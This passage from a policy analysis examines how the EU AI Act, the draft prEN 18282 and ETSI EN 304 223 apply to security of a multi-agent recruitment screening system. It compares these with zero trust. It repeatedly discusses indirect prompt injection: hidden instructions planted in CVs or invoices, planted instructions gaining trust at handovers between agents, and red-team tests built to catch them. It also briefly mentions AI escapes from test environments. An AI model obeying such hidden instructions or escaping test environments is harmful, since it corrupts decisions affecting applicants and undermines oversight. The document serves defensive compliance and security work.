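Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

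These duties apply whatever the model's customers use it for, so the invoice company may benefit from them indirectly. But they don't make its payments safe, because a developer could protect a model's weights perfectly and still sell a model that follows instructions hidden in an invoice. The incident duty has become more prominent since the summer's escapes from test environments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

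### Provider and deployer when the parts come from different firms

The model, agents and tools in the screening system might come from four or five firms. Which firm is the provider depends on who combines the parts and for what purpose.

| Arrangement | Provider of the screening system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A software firm sells the complete system under its own name | The software firm | The employer |
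| The employer assembles bought parts into a system for its own use | The employer | The employer |
| The employer sets a general-purpose orchestrator to ranking applicants | The employer, because it changed the purpose | The employer |
| The employer adds another firm's scoring agent to a finished system | The employer if the modification is substantial, otherwise the software firm | The employer |

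In the third arrangement, an employer could easily become a provider by accident, for example if a personnel manager asks an assistant bought for office work to rank some CVs. The employer would then take on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The original supplier must share information and provide technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will probably put that exclusion in their terms.

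The developer of the underlying model has its own duties under the Act but doesn't become the provider of the screening system merely by supplying the model. Article 25 requires the developer and the provider to agree in writing on what information and help the developer will supply. Firms that publish free, open-source tools are exempt, so if the screening system relies on a free MCP server, the provider may have nobody to ask about its security.

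The 2024 text doesn't mention agents. Its definition of an AI system covers them, because it includes machines with "varying levels of autonomy", but several questions about groups of agents remain open:

- Is the group one AI system or several? A firm that sells a scoring agent for evaluating candidates is the provider of a high-risk system in its own right. The firm that builds the orchestrator may be the provider of another. Each could assess its own product properly while neither tests the handover between them, where Peters-Gill and colleagues found that planted instructions can gain trust.
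- Does a new tool count as a substantial modification? The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the purpose. An agent that finds a new tool during a task could make such a change without anyone deciding to. A provider can reduce the uncertainty by assessing a fixed list of tools and blocking the rest.
- Is an outside agent a component? If the orchestrator uses A2A to ask a university's agent to confirm a degree, the university might be a supplier with duties under Article 25, or merely a source of data.

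Contracts can settle who pays for a failure, but they can't change whom the Act treats as the provider.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A provider needs to know what "appropriate" cybersecurity means before it can claim to have achieved it. EU product law usually supplies such detail through harmonised standards, which go through four steps:

1. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard for particular legal requirements. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas, including logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.
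2. A committee of experts drafts the text. Commission representatives attend but don't write it.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote. A second, formal vote normally follows, but CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary shortcut that skips it if the first result is positive. Outstanding comments then wait for the next version.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

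From then on, authorities must presume that a system which conforms to the standard meets the corresponding requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system's compliance has to disprove it. The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers those requirements, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. Following the standard is voluntary, and a provider may prove compliance in another way.

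The presumption is particularly useful in recruitment because the Act lets providers of these systems assess their own conformity without an outside body. A regulator might not examine that assessment until something has gone wrong. A provider that followed a harmonised standard will then be in a much stronger position than one that relied on its own judgement.

Only one harmonised standard is available so far. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the reference to EN 18286, on quality management, on 19 October 2026. The Commission had asked for a new standard because the goals of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the Act's. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed the standards on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity as still under development in July, and the European Parliament briefing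 described the same situation in October.

Committees whose work few outsiders can follow are deciding much of what the AI Act will require in practice. In November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make that work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282

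The standard meant to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15 is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that it went to national bodies for comment in May 2026, with publication forecast for 12 January 2027. In Germany, the public could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). If the forecast holds, the Commission will have almost eleven months to assess the standard before the recruitment duties apply. However, CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines of April and August 2025 for the whole set of standards.

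Under the draft, a provider first describes the system's circumstances, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures and tests them. For each main kind of attack, the measures fall into five groups: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The tests include red-teaming, and the provider needs criteria for deciding whether the system passes.

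The definitions include indirect prompt injection, and the wording fits the hidden lines in both the invoice and the CV. The coverage of agents looks thin, though. Agents, delegation and permissions to use tools do not appear in any heading. Threats to generative models, including language models, are covered in a single clause of about a page, compared with about eleven pages for the other kinds of attack. A provider could apply the general method to a group of agents, but would have to work out for itself that the handovers between them need testing.

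The draft prEN 18282 also leaves conventional cybersecurity for the underlying infrastructure to other standards. This includes much of zero trust, such as network segmentation and staff logins. A provider could therefore follow the draft closely while its agents shared one password, but the presumption of conformity would not cover the password. The provider would need other evidence for that part of its security, and a zero trust design could supply some.

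The draft standard accepts that some techniques aren't "reasonably attainable" for every system and allows alternatives that the provider justifies in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while defences against prompt injection are changing so quickly, but two providers could follow even the finished standard and build systems with very different protection.

### ETSI EN 304 223 and its British origins

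ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, has already completed a second European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to the UK government's voluntary code of practice on AI security and to earlier guidelines from the British and US cybersecurity agencies. Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* also links the standard's forerunner, a technical specification from April 2025, to the UK's public consultation on the code.

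The standard has 13 principles in five phases:

| Phase | Principles | Example from the screening system |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats<br>2. Design for security as well as performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility | The designers decide which systems the scoring agent may reach |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate | Testers submit CVs with hidden instructions |
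| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Recruiters learn how the ranking can fail |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates<br>12. Monitor behaviour | Staff investigate a sudden change in the scores |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | The employer deletes old applications securely |

Each principle contains provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Most provisions apply to developers or to system operators, the firms that embed and run a system. ETSI notes that developers can be providers under the AI Act, and that system operators can be deployers, or providers if they change the system.

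The standard defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect. The "not" is probably a drafting error and needs correcting. Read literally, the definition excludes a rejected job applicant, who isn't a user of the AI system either, so the standard leaves out the people whom the Act's recruitment rules mainly protect.

Companies don't have to follow EN 304 223, although national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for an AI cybersecurity standard, and EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian catalogue entry, lists no directive or regulation as the basis for ETSI's text. Following the standard therefore creates no presumption of conformity with the Act. A provider can still use conformity with the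 standard as evidence, and an employer can require it in a contract.

### ETSI's access and monitoring rules compared with zero trust

EN 304 223 contains several of the ideas behind zero trust without using the term. Its requirements for when a system must check a request are mostly less strict than those of zero trust.

| Subject | What ETSI requires or recommends | How zero trust differs |
|---|---|---|
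| Permissions | An AI system gets only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, after a risk assessment | It limits permission to each session and task |
| Access control | Developers and operators evaluate their access controls and identify suitable measures for models, data and interfaces | It requires a decision before access, under a policy that can take in current conditions |
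| Development environments | Developers separate these from other environments and apply least privilege | It applies the same rule to every environment |
| Inventory | Organisations list their assets and the connections between them | It also monitors the condition of those assets |
| Logs | Operators record system and user actions | It feeds what the logs show into later access decisions |
| Behaviour | Operators should analyse logs for anomalies and follow performance over time | It can refuse a request because of unusual behaviour |

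Suppose the scoring agent has permission to read the employer's whole applicant database because it sometimes needs earlier applications. An operator could assess that permission once, conclude that the agent needs it, and meet ETSI's requirement for years. Under zero trust, the agent would get access only to the records for the current vacancy, and only until the session ends. Zero trust is better here because an attacker who hijacked the agent would reach 400 applications instead of several years' worth.

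ETSI goes further on model behaviour, with requirements that do not follow from access checks. Developers and operators have to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and operators have to test them before deployment. Developers should also treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests.

Neither approach reliably stops the hidden line in the CV. The ETSI document mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction and requires checks and sanitisation of data and inputs, but it has no provision on text passed between agents. An operator could meet the sanitisation requirement with a simple filter for known phrases.

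### Zero trust as evidence of compliance

The Act doesn't prescribe an architecture. A provider could use zero trust, information-flow control, a single locked-down computer or some combination, provided that the result is appropriate to the risks. If it chooses zero trust, its records would help it comply with several of the Act's articles but wouldn't fully satisfy any of them.

| Article | What zero trust records can show | What the provider or employer still needs |
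|---|---|---|
| 9 | Access limits reduce an identified risk of misuse | An assessment of the risks to applicants' rights |
| 12 | Which agent requested which data, and when | A record of how each score came about |
| 14 | Staff can cut off an agent quickly | A recruiter who understands the ranking and can overturn it |
| 15 | An intruder would have difficulty reaching the scoring agent | Tests of accuracy and of resistance to hidden instructions |
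| 26 | Only authorised recruiters opened the ranking | Trained overseers, and notice to applicants that the employer uses the system |

The difference is clearest when nobody attacks the system. Suppose 40 of the 400 applicants have had a career break and none of them reaches the top 100. If career breaks had no connection with the scores, the chance of this would be less than 0.75⁴⁰, or about 1 in 100,000. The provider would have strong reason to investigate, especially if most of the 40 were women. There might be a legitimate explanation, such as a qualification that few of them held. But the zero trust logs would contain no warning, because every agent had permission to read and score the applications.

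Some providers will reasonably find a duty to be "appropriate" too vague to build to until the harmonised standards arrive. A fixed architecture would be easier to audit, but it could encourage providers to install the required components and stop looking for unfair rankings. Providers that can't wait for prEN 18282 could record each risk to applicants, the safeguard chosen for it and the test it passed. The record would list zero trust as the safeguard against some of the risks, alongside the test results for hidden instructions and career breaks.
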